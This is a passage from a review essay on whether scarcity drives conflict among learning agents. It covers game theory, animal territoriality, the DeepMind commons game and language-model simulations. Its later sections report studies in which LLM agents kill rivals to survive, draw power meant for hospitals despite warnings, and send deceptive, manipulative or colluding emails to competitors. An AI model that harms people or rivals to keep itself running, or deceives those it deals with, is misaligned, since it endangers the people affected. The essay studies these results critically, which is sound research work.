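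Timing can also separate the prize from the opportunity cost. According to Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, the low opportunity cost of fighting explains why civil wars follow sudden drops in income, but not why poor countries have more of them. A bad year makes work less rewarding now, while whatever the winner captures may bring in income for years.

In the harvester model, with the fixed cost included, a steady supply of 0.8 apples per step is slightly too high for an attack to be worthwhile, and the attacker loses half an apple. But if the orchard fails for five steps and then recovers, an agent that spends those steps aiming gives up no apples and gains 1.5 from the attack, even though average supply has barely changed. Unpredictable supply could therefore provoke attacks that a steady shortage would not, provided the agents have learned that the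 apples come back.

### When shortage raises the stakes

So far, each apple has been worth the same to an agent, however many it already has. If each extra apple instead matters less than the last, the same prize adds more reward for an agent that has little. Suppose an agent's reward is the square root of its apples. Winning 5 apples adds 1 to the reward of an agent that has 4, but only about 0.25 to that of an agent that has 100. If injury reduces reward by the same amount for both, the Hawk-Dove formula predicts about four times as many hawks in a population of the poorer agents.

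A survival threshold has a sharper effect. Suppose each harvester needs 6 apples every 30 steps to stay in the game, with the fixed cost of attack still at 1. Sharing peacefully provides enough if the supply is at least 0.4 per step, while attacking provides enough if it is at least 0.28. Between these two levels, an agent can survive only by attacking, so it should accept almost any risk to do so. Below 0.28, even a successful attacker starves. Here too, the pressure to fight is greatest at an intermediate level of shortage.

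Neither mechanism operated in Gathering, where every apple earned 1 point and nobody could starve. An experiment that gives agents a need to eat therefore tests a different and more plausible version of the claim. The two mechanisms may make its agents fight more under scarcity than the agents in Gathering did.

Capped rewards can have the opposite effect. If an agent earns nothing for apples beyond its tenth, then once it has ten, fighting over something else has no opportunity cost.

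### Resources worth defending

Animals show both patterns. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, Brown (1964) sought to explain why some birds defend large territories, others only a nest, and others nothing. He argued that birds are aggressive over a resource only when it is both in short supply and economically defendable, meaning that the benefit of holding it outweighs the time, energy and risk of injury involved in defending it.

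Brandt's cormorant, a seabird of the Pacific coast, takes all its food from the open sea. No bird could defend a feeding area there, so Brown would not expect cormorants to evolve feeding territories, however fierce the competition for fish. They do defend the few feet around their nests, and good nesting space is often limited. In the same season, then, the birds fight over nesting space but not over fish, and we could not predict this from scarcity alone.

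Sage grouse have plenty of food in the breeding season, so a male would waste his time defending a feeding area. The young don't need their fathers to feed them either, so the males can compete for mates at communal display grounds, where fights and bloodstained plumage are common. The reward for winning is large. In one field study, dominant males accounted for 74% of 174 observed matings. Abundant food does not cause these fights by itself, but it leaves the males time to fight over matings, which they can't share.

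Brown also considered food and population together, for birds with large territories. When birds are few, he expected little or no defence if food is dense, and expected defence of the food to matter most if it is sparse. When food and birds are both plentiful, as when warblers gather during an outbreak of caterpillars, he suggested that males still fight for space because a bird without a territory cannot breed. This last case depends on a reward for keeping others out, which a learned agent would have only if its designers scored it relative to its rivals or if places were limited.

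This suggests varying the layout of the apples in the apple game as well as their number. A single dense patch is easy to guard, but the same apples scattered over a large map would take so long to defend that c would exceed any gain. Brown's theory concerns natural selection over many generations, but a trial-and-error learner faces the same limits on time and risk.

### Why rivals fail to strike a deal

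Even if one side would get more from fighting than from peaceful sharing, both sides might do better still by agreeing on an unequal split. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made this the central puzzle about war. Suppose two agents dispute 10 apples, each would win a fight half the time, and each would lose 1 apple by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 5 − 1 = 4 apples from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 4. As long as fighting involves some loss, such a split exists whether the prize is 10 apples or 10,000. Neither scarcity nor abundance is therefore enough to make agents that can bargain fight, because something must also stop them from reaching a deal.

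Fearon's first such obstacle is private information. Each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get a larger share. Talk alone may then be unconvincing, so a side may fight to prove its strength. A shortage could make this worse by giving agents a reason to exaggerate how badly they need the resource, though Fearon's argument also applies to disputes over plentiful goods.

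Another obstacle is commitment. Two sides may both know of a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. One cause is an advantage in striking first. Suppose two agents are contesting 10 apples, whoever attacks first wins them all 70% of the time, and each agent loses 1 apple by fighting. Each could then expect 7 − 1 = 6 apples from a surprise attack, and no split can give both of them 6. If each instead loses 2.5 apples by fighting, each could expect only 4.5 from attacking, and an equal split holds. But if the prize grows to 25 apples while the loss from fighting stays at 2.5, each could expect 15, and again no split can give both that much, because the loss is now smaller relative to the prize. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal between states, and thinks they more often make other obstacles harder to overcome.

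Repeated dealings usually help two sides keep an agreement, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon points out that this fails if the first betrayal eliminates the victim for good, as when one gunslinger shoots another in the back. In Gathering, a tagged agent comes back, so agents with a memory could keep a truce by threatening to retaliate. That threat would not deter an AI agent that could permanently delete its rival.

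Rivals may also be unable to commit to a deal when their relative strength is shifting. A side that expects to become weaker may attack now because it can't trust its rival to stay generous later. Fearon stresses that fear of having to accept a bad bargain later is enough to motivate this, even if the weakening side doesn't expect to be attacked. Growth that favours one side could therefore start a fight even while both are getting richer.

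Fearon finds his third explanation, that some goods cannot be divided, less convincing because the parties can usually take turns, draw lots, or compensate the loser. Two programs that need the same port could alternate. But taking turns works only if the first to hold the port gives it up, so the programs must still solve the commitment problem.

### A model in which scarcity helps cooperators

Requejo and Camacho (2018), in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, find that scarcity can reduce conflict rather than increase it, in a model whose agents have no memory and can't recognise one another. Each agent holds either one unit of resource or none. Every agent receives new units from the environment at the same average rate, γ, and an agent that gets a second unit splits into two. Deaths keep the population size constant. Cooperators don't attack. Defectors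 that hold a unit attack others at random, at a rate α, and steal whatever their victims have. In each attack, a defector loses its own unit with probability q.

The outcome depends on q and on the ratio β = α/γ, which increases as resources become scarce. When β is below a threshold of roughly 1/q³, defectors take over completely. Above it, cooperators survive alongside defectors but never displace them entirely. For q = 0.5, the exact threshold is 7.58.

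Scarcity helps here because a defector needs a unit of resource to attack. When units arrive slowly, most defectors have none most of the time, and the few holding a unit can't wipe out the cooperators. In the mixed population, the share of defectors holding a unit is proportional to 1/β. The number of attacks per agent is therefore proportional to γ, so halving the supply halves the attacks.

The result relies on special assumptions, including that something other than the resource, such as space, fixes the size of the population. In Requejo and Camacho's earlier models, where the resource limited the population, a smaller supply produced fewer agents but the same proportion of defectors. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) also shows that one common trade-off, between using a resource quickly and using it efficiently, does not let cooperators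 and defectors coexist in a well-mixed population. However, Requejo and Camacho cite experiments in which cooperative yeast and bacteria survived at low concentrations of glucose, as their model predicts.

These agents inherit their behaviour and cannot change it, so the model describes selection among fixed types rather than learning. Its mechanism could still apply to learned agents if attacking used up the scarce resource, for example if an agent needed computing time to sabotage a rival for the same computing time. Attacking did not use up apples in Gathering, where an agent with none could fire as often as one with hundreds.

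### Assumptions and predicted directions

| Assumption | Predicted effect of greater scarcity on fighting |
|---|---|
| Two harvesters, and an attack costs only time | Starts below a certain supply and continues at every lower level |
| The same, with a fixed cost per attack | Rises, then stops when supply is very low |
| More harvesters share the supply, and an attack removes one | Falls as harvesters are added |
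| Each prize is worth less, and injury costs the same (Hawk-Dove) | Falls |
| Prizes are worth the same but harder to find elsewhere (Hawk-Dove) | Rises |
| Prize and opportunity cost shrink in proportion (contest model) | Stays the same |
| The shortage is brief and the prize lasts | Rises |
| Agents need a minimum to survive | Rises, then falls once even winners starve |
| The resource costs too much to defend (Brown) | No fighting at any level |
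| Rivals can make and enforce deals (Fearon) | No fighting at any level, unless private information gets in the way |
| Attacking uses up the scarce resource (Requejo and Camacho) | Falls |

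## When the agents cause the shortage themselves

In Gathering, the experimenters set the supply, and the agents could not change it by picking greedily. The supply of many other shared resources depends on how they are used. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives the example of fisheries, where how much a boat gains by fishing hard depends on the stock of fish, and the stock depends on how many boats have been fishing hard. For such resources, comparing attack rates under "scarce" and "abundant" conditions is not a simple test, because the agents' behaviour, including their attacks, helps determine which condition they end up in.

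The main evidence on learned agents that can cause a shortage themselves comes from the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, which Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind published the same year as Gathering.

### The commons game

Twelve agents gather apples on a shared map and earn 1 point for each. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. With five or more, the chance is 10% per step. It drops to 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A bare patch therefore stays bare until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

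Suppose a patch has five spots arranged in a cross, all close enough to count as neighbours. Its growth depends on how many apples the agents leave:

| Apples left | Chance that each empty spot regrows, per step | Apples the whole patch grows per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has this patch to itself and always leaves three apples will collect about 100 in an episode. If it strips the patch, it gets five. But if a rival is about to arrive and strip the patch, the rival will get any apples the first agent leaves. The first agent then does better to take everything at once or to keep the rival away. Protecting the patch is thus a motive for attack that did not exist in Gathering, where a rival could take apples but could not stop them from growing back.

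An agent can keep a rival away by firing a "time-out beam" five squares wide. A single hit removes the target for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit doesn't directly change anyone's score. In earlier laboratory games with human participants, players could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues considered the beam more realistic because it works inside the game instead of only changing the scores. Their agents were deep Q-networks of the same size as those in Gathering, each learning only from its own reward.

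A group can do badly while one member does well, so the team tracked four measures of the whole group. Here Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects in an episode, N is the number of agents, and T is the number of steps.

- **Efficiency** is the total harvest per step, (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/T.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ). It is 1 if all twelve agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 if one agent collects everything.
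- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, while a steady harvest that ends with bare ground at step 200 gives about 100.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step. It is 12 if nobody is serving a time-out, and every hit lowers it by 25/1,000, or 0.025.

The peace measure therefore falls only when a shot hits, so a drop could mean that agents are firing more often or aiming better. The Gathering measure also counted misses, so the two can't be compared directly.

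### Plenty, collapse and fighting

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples, but lone agents don't always learn this. An agent can cause a shortage without a rival if it learns to harvest faster than it learns to hold back. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024), a lone agent whose network evolved as it foraged quickly became greedy and used up its resource. It began to harvest more moderately only when nothing was left to regrow, and it died. In other runs, with a form of Q-learning, 16% of the agents survived to the end because they had failed to learn the greedy strategy.

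With twelve agents, the commons game went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call "naïvety", lasted about 900 episodes. The agents began by acting at random, which included firing the beam, and picked apples when they came across them. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode. The agents got no benefit from tagging and soon learned not to do it, so peace rose.

The next phase, "tragedy", lasted from about episode 900 to episode 1,500. The agents had become so good at finding and picking apples that the stock could not recover. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting randomly. A recording from around episode 1,100 shows no apples left on the map about halfway through the episode.

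In the third phase, "maturity", agents began to fight. They learned that when apples were very scarce, they could tag a rival and take the apples it would otherwise have taken. This early behavior supports the claim that scarcity promotes conflict, but as training went on, the agents learned to tag one another "in situations of greater and greater abundance". Peace kept falling while the harvest and the stock recovered, eventually to slightly above their first-phase levels.

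Someone studying the same game could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which episodes they compared. Between episodes 500 and 1,600, apples became scarce and fighting broke out. Between episodes 1,100 and 3,900, apples became plentiful again and fighting increased. Apple stocks were healthy in both the first phase and at the end of training, but there was much more tagging at the end. The number of apples on the map can't explain that difference by itself, since the agents had changed in the meantime.

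### Fighting over apples that are still there

Tagging could have spread for at least three reasons. Agents may have learned to tag when apples were scarce and then kept the habit, as the maze agent in an earlier example kept collecting useless keys. They may also have learned that a rival near a healthy patch threatens its future growth, as in the five-spot example. Finally, their aim may simply have improved. More hits would have left fewer agents harvesting, which would have made apples more plentiful, so tagging would have helped create the abundance in which it was happening. Perolat and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these explanations.

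The second explanation fits the payoffs well. In the simple harvester model, with twelve agents and removals lasting 25 steps, an attacker would gain only if aiming took less than 2.3 steps. The commons game favors attackers more than this model does, because one hit is enough to remove a rival, a wide beam can hit several at once, and only nearby agents compete for a given patch. The attacker may also save a patch that would otherwise never grow back, a benefit the model leaves out.

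Apples in the third phase were also abundant only in a loose sense. There were many, but each one an agent picked slowed the growth of those around it, and twelve unrestrained agents could still empty the map. This part of the finding is good evidence that agents can keep fighting when there are plenty of apples in sight, but it doesn't show that they would fight over a supply they could not exhaust.

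### How fighting kept the stock alive

Frequent tagging left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so they picked apples from the patches more slowly. When Perolat and colleagues tested this by disabling the tagging beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

This comparison tested the effect of fighting directly, and removing the agents' means of fighting lowered the supply. The evidence that scarcity started the fighting is mainly that scarcity came first during training. So in this game, the effect of conflict on resources is better tested than the effect of scarcity on conflict.

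Some fighting helped the group, but too much reduced its harvest. The team mixed agents that tagged with agents that did not, in different proportions, and compared their harvests. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better by tagging no matter how many others tagged, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve to tag. But the average harvest was highest when only five tagged, so the agents had replaced their social dilemma over harvesting with one over tagging. Some removals protected the stock, but universal tagging wasted time and kept too many agents out of play.

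The incentives had looked different early in training. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagging agent with a peaceful one lowered the harvest of every other agent, tagging or peaceful. After 3,000 episodes, with more than five peaceful agents in the group, the same replacement helped the remaining taggers, who gained an easy victim, and hurt the other peaceful agents, who faced one more competitor.

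*Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the same game, describes this outcome as sustainability through the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. That is accurate for groups of armed agents with these rules, but other agents can sustain a resource through restraint. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) trained agents on a simpler resource grid, using a method that leads them to back off when the environment shows signs of stress. Over 30 runs, they had fewer conflicts per step than agents trained without it and left more of the resource at the end of each episode. These conflicts were clashes over the same spot, which are closer to crowding than to attack. Still, the stock recovered as clashes fell, whereas in the commons game it recovered as tagging rose.

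### Holding a territory

An agent that could keep others out of part of the map would have the same reason as a lone agent to spare the apples there. To see whether agents would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. The armed agent settled in a small part of the map, drove others out, and kept a healthy stock of apples there. It collected more apples than the unarmed agents, which roamed over the rest of the map and largely stripped it. Within the same episode, apples stayed abundant only in the area that an agent defended by force.

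A second set of experiments armed all the agents and varied the walls between maps. Three of the maps had the same number of apples in the same positions. One enclosed them in regions with a single entrance, another added two more entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls. Rewards were much less equal where a single entrance made it easy to keep others out, because the first agent to learn to do so could collect far more than the rest. This advantage eventually faded on the basic single-entrance map, but on a fourth map, where one of the enclosed regions grew apples faster, the other agents never caught up.

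These results resemble Brown's argument, made about birds, that animals fight for a resource when they can defend it without too much effort or risk. The layout changed who got the apples even though the apples had not changed. The published comparison covers equality and individual rewards, but not how often agents tagged one another on each map. A map with one entrance might have less fighting if an agent guarding the entrance deters intruders. We can't tell from an unequal harvest whether an agent gets its large share by constantly tagging others or by being left alone.

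DeepMind later included versions of the commons game in its test suite. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe a map whose rooms a single agent can defend, which turns one hard group problem into several easier problems for individuals. They think it is easier for agents to learn to harvest sustainably if they first learn to exclude others. In another version, a room has two entrances, so two agents must each guard a door and trust the other not to overharvest. Taking turns could produce the same total harvest with less inequality, but Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents learn it spontaneously. (Their main score, the average reward of the agents under test, would not have rewarded it either.)

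In the open version of the map, the agents under test meet two visitors that overharvest. The recommended solution is for the agents to harvest with restraint and zap any visitor that gets too close to a patch. A count of attacks would make such a group look aggressive, even though the attacks protect the supply.

### When plenty brings more agents

The agents in the commons game could use up all the resources on the map, but they could not reproduce. When a population can grow, the added agents may consume any extra supply. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2018), a subpopulation grows during training when its average return rises. Resources per agent can then become scarce even when the total is large. Several studies of evolving populations show this process, but they provide much less evidence about fighting.

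*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) adapts the commons game to a population of thousands. Each agent has a small neural network with a memory and receives no reward. Agents that keep their energy high enough reproduce, with random changes to the network, and the map never resets. Population and food rose and fell in cycles, because the population grew when food was plentiful and then depleted it. The system collapsed in three of the five runs.

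The team then tested 50 evolved agents, one at a time, in small worlds with different amounts of food. They measured greediness as the share of short periods with food in view in which the agent ate. Nine of the 50 were significantly greedier when food was scarce. When food was plentiful, these nine stayed near it and let it spread. When the team let agents reproduce during a test, average consumption rose as newcomers arrived, then slowed again as the agents dispersed. The agents had no way to attack, so the study contains no evidence about conflict in the sense used here.

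Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, come closer to varying supply as the claim requires. Their simulated prey eat food that appears at a set rate, and their predators eat the prey. Each animal learns its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning, but inherits what it finds rewarding, such as eating, moving, or having prey or predators in view. The team compared three rates of food growth:

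| Food items per step | Average prey | Average predators | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 375 | 18.5 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 349 | 23.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.6 | 342 | 25.4 | 5 of 13 |

More food led to more predators but not more prey, so prey in the richest world faced about 50% more predators relative to their own numbers than prey in the poorest. With less food, more of the prey evolved to find the sight of other prey unrewarding, and they lived more solitary lives. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that foraging alone matters more than the safety of a group when food is short. If so, scarcity led these agents to avoid their rivals, an alternative to fighting that the small shared map in Gathering hardly allowed.

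The study did not measure fighting over food. Its prey could not attack one another, and its predators killed their food rather than competitors for it. The results for the richest world also come only from the five of thirteen runs in which both species survived. Abundance made the system much more likely to collapse, so the surviving runs may not be typical.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) built worlds where more than 60,000 agents can evolve on one map and can attack each other. An attack kills every agent in the nine squares ahead, and the attacker can then eat what the victims were carrying. The team varied richness only in worlds where they had switched attacks off. When they increased the share of the map that started with biomass (the material agents need to reproduce) eightfold, from 1/16 to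 1/2, the largest population grew from about 1,600 to about 5,350, so much of the added supply went into additional agents.

In a separate experiment in which agents could attack, Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage of an attack so that a single hit no longer killed. Attacks became less frequent, and the population grew. They had not changed the rules for growing food, so reducing the damage was enough to make the agents more peaceful. Varying richness while agents can attack would combine the two experiments and come close to a direct test of the claim in an evolving population.

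*Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026) varied crowding directly. Its agents move between a richer and a poorer region and choose how much effort to put into competing for resources there. More agents in the same space pushed the population towards universal high effort, even when both regions were equally rich. The model measures effort, not attacks. Crowded agents could work harder for their share and still shoot less, so the result doesn't contradict the harvester model, in which adding rivals made it less worthwhile to remove any one of them.

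### When depletion favours cooperation

Feedback between behaviour and supply can also work against the claim that scarcity makes agents more prone to conflict. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) uses one of a family of models in which individuals earn more by defecting when the resource is plentiful and more by cooperating when it is depleted. Defectors run the resource down, cooperators then spread and restore it, and defection becomes attractive again. If the resource responds quickly enough, the cycle settles into a steady state. Scarcity leads to cooperation here because the modellers chose payoffs that reward it, so the models show that this pattern is possible but not that learned agents follow it. Defection in these models also means overusing the resource and doesn't involve attacking anyone.

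*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) suggests a way that real learners might come to behave similarly. Its agents, some of which learned to imitate how sustainably others harvested, played the commons game and nearly exhausted the apples before they recovered. The paper offers the intuition that each agent's choices affect the others more when apples are scarce, which makes it easier to learn to reciprocate. The claim overlooks that when a shortage makes rivals matter more to each other, a learner can respond either by removing them or by coordinating with them.

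### Before the fighting, after it, or both

When a report says that scarcity and fighting occurred together, readers should therefore ask which came first. Answering that requires at least a record of stock and attacks at every step from the start of training. In the commons game, such a record shows that the stock collapsed before the first serious fighting and recovered after it. An average over all of training would hide this order, and a single measurement at the end would show only plentiful stock and many agents shooting at each other.

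Timing alone can still mislead, because agents may attack in anticipation of a shortage, or may not have learned to attack well until about the time the stock collapsed. Two interventions would help separate the causes. An experimenter could test whether scarcity drives the fighting by refilling the patches automatically, however much the agents pick, and seeing whether the attacks stop. The experimenter could also test whether fighting changes the supply by disabling the weapon and watching the stock, as Perolat and colleagues did. The nearest substitute for the refilling test is Gathering, where apples regrew on a fixed schedule, but that game had two agents instead of twelve, and its patches could not die.

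## Repeating the test with language-model agents in simulated worlds

Unlike the agents in Gathering and the commons game, a language model already has habits from earlier training when it faces a shortage. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and in most cases its developers have then trained it further to be helpful and avoid harm. An experimenter describes a world to it in words, including how much food is left, and asks it to choose its next action.

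Whether an attack would benefit an agent is a weaker predictor of its behavior when the agent is a language model. A language model can attack on its first turn, before it has ever gained from an attack, or refuse to attack when it would benefit. It also learns of the shortage through text, so the wording can matter as much as the amount of food.

Six experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing the claim directly, but none varies only the resource supply and counts attacks between agents at each level.

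### Two agents and no food

The closest test is in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, which adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents gathering food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stands still. It gains 50 from a food source and dies when its energy runs out. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but gives the agent no goal.

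In the main test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each in a world with no food at all. Standing still would keep each alive for about 20 steps, and killing the other at once could at most double that. The researchers ran the test with the normal prompt and again with one extra sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." These are the shares of trials in which each model's agents attacked or shared:

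| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

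The abstract reports attack rates of over 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. Five of the eight models never attacked. They include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

All these rates come from worlds without food. The researchers also ran worlds with food, but these make a poor comparison. In one, agents multiplied peacefully, but the researchers had disabled attacking and sharing. In another, up to 60 agents could attack or share over 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked. GPT-4o agents therefore seem to have shared less and attacked more without food, as the claim predicts. But the number of agents and the length of the run also differed, and the researchers give no attack rates for the world with food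 to compare with the 83%.

Zero food is also an odd level of scarcity to test. In the harvester model with a survival threshold, the pressure to fight was greatest at an intermediate shortage, where only a successful attacker could survive. With no food, the winner of a fight also starves, but later. The agents did not know that no food was coming, so they could still have had reason to attack in order to survive longer.

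The researchers suggest that these habits come from human text, which is full of reasoning about survival. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained on different text. All eight models learned from human writing, yet most never attacked. Something else must matter too, perhaps the later training developers use to discourage harm.

### Taking power from hospitals

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, varied supply properly but measured harm to outsiders rather than to rivals. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model try to stay powered for 13 turns, and each needs 12.5 units of energy to do so. They can draw on a shared battery, transfer energy to one another, or tap a city grid for 10 units at a time. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that tapping it harms people.

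Mohammadi and Yavari set three levels of supply. In the scarce condition, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. In the moderate condition, the agents start with 15 units each, and in the abundant condition with 30, so nobody needs to draw anything. The pair ran 11 models ten times at each level. The table shows the average number of times per run that the four agents tapped the grid:

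| Model | Scarce | Moderate | Abundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 21.0 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
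| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Five models tapped the grid significantly more under scarcity than under abundance: the top four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. For the other six, the change was small enough to be chance. The choice of model mattered far more than the supply. Four copies of o4-mini with twice the energy they needed tapped the grid about 27 times per run, while four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly touched it even when they were dying. (Only 45% of the Haiku agents survived the scarce condition. They could all have lived by sharing the battery equally.)

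Across all 11 models, the average number of taps rises from 11.2 under abundance to 13.4 under moderate supply and 14.4 under scarcity. About two-thirds of the increase comes between the first two conditions, in which every agent already had enough to survive, so real need can't explain that part. Mistaken beliefs about need might explain it. On turn 5, for example, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent reasoned, "My power is at 16, which is dangerously low," although it could need at most 9 more units. It mistakenly believed it was short of energy, an extreme case of Homer-Dixon's point that scarcity depends partly on beliefs.

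The experiment is good evidence that a smaller supply can make some language models behave worse. It is weaker evidence about conflict, because the agents had no means of attacking each other and the people they harmed were not competing with them. The grid was also unlimited at every supply level, so only the legitimate energy was scarce.

### Half as many jobs

In *The Energy Society*, five small language models spend energy on every word they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. The researchers counted collisions, in which several agents attempt the same job and those who succeed split the reward. When they halved the number of jobs, collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run among agents told to maximise their own energy, and from 8.6 to 10.0 among agents told to maximise the group's. These estimates are imprecise because each condition had only five runs, and the results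 varied widely between runs.

Collisions also increased when the researchers made it easier for agents to keep their energy. In the standard version, larger models use more energy per word, and the two largest ran out in every run. Without that extra energy use, all five agents stayed active throughout, and collisions rose to about 19 per run for self-interested agents and 20 for cooperative ones. Halving the jobs and relaxing the energy limits therefore both increased crowding, in the second case largely because more agents stayed active.

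Neither of these is an attack. The study did include one, sabotage that made a job worthless to everyone, but the researchers tested it only with the usual 12 jobs. One of the five agents used it, four times in all, and only when told to maximise its own energy. This restraint may not reflect reluctance to do harm. Sabotage used up 10 units of energy and the agent's whole turn, and destroying one job in twelve gained the saboteur nothing, so an agent concerned only with its own energy should have avoided it. Nobody has tested whether that changes with six jobs or three.

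### Low stock and misleading messages

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked at shortages that arose in the course of business. The simulation they studied typically has four language models, each running a vending-machine company at the same location for a simulated year. The models compete for the same customers, can email each other, and score points only for their own profits. The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years, involving 13 models.

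A language-model judge labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to fix prices or otherwise collude. The odds of an email getting this label were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that simulation. If 10 in 100 emails were misaligned at normal stock, about 15 in 100 would be at low stock.

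The link weakened when Li and colleagues changed the judge. The odds ratio was 1.36 with a Gemini model and 1.31 with a GPT model, and both 95% confidence intervals included 1, the value that means no link. When the team counted only emails that all three judges had flagged, the odds ratio fell to 1.10. This doesn't refute the original result, because the stricter rule reduced the number of misaligned emails from 325 to 192, and the new interval, from 0.71 to 1.70, still includes the original estimate of 1.58. The link remained statistically significant under a majority vote of the three judges.

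In an exploratory breakdown by type of email, low stock went with much more manipulation (an odds ratio of 8.6, though the interval runs from 2.6 to 39) but hardly any more false claims (1.07). For collusion and threats together, the ratio was 0.86, with an interval wide enough to allow a large change in either direction. The evidence for a scarcity effect therefore rests on manipulation, the category that the judges interpreted least consistently, and we have no sign that agents with low stock made more threats.

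Low stock is also an unusual form of scarcity. Outside suppliers kept selling, so an agent could run low because it had ordered badly or had no cash. The team defined low stock relative to each simulation, so a quarter of the observations would count as low however rich the world was. The result therefore compares agents at better and worse moments, not in rich and poor environments. The team also did not assign the shortages, so something else, such as general disarray in the business, could have caused both the low stock and the bad emails.

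A rival's recent behaviour had a slightly larger and more robust association with sending misaligned emails than stock did. An agent that had received a misaligned email from a competitor among its last five had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. A shortage might therefore matter most if it prompts the first misaligned email, after which the agents could keep replying in kind, but the data can't show that this happened.

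### Johnson's game and the ratio of 0.5

Johnson varied supply more thoroughly than anyone else here, but his game, described earlier, measures whether agents overload a resource, not whether they attack each other. The resource can serve between one and six of the seven agents. If it can serve everyone who tries to use it, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If too many try, the scores reverse.

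Each agent contains a small language model that reads recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next one. Outside code adds up the probabilities the model gives to every level of demand that the resource could serve. Call this sum f, the forecast chance that there will be room. The agent then tries for the resource with probability

p·f + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is its disposition. When f is 0.8, a pure follower (p = 1) tries 80% of the time and a pure contrarian (p = 0) tries 20% of the time. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

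1. Identical agents try independently, with a probability equal to capacity divided by population.
2. Identical agents adjust their dispositions after wins and losses.
3. Agents with different language models keep fixed dispositions.
4. Agents with different language models adjust their dispositions.
5. Agents like those at level 4 also form groups with others of similar disposition.

He calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the other levels with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. With one place for seven agents, the simplest agents overload the resource in about 26% of rounds, far below the 91.5% already reported for level 5. With six places, they still overload it in about 34% of rounds, because all seven sometimes try at once, while agents at levels 4 and 5 almost never do. The crossover near a capacity-to-population ratio of 0.5 also appeared with 11 and 15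 agents.

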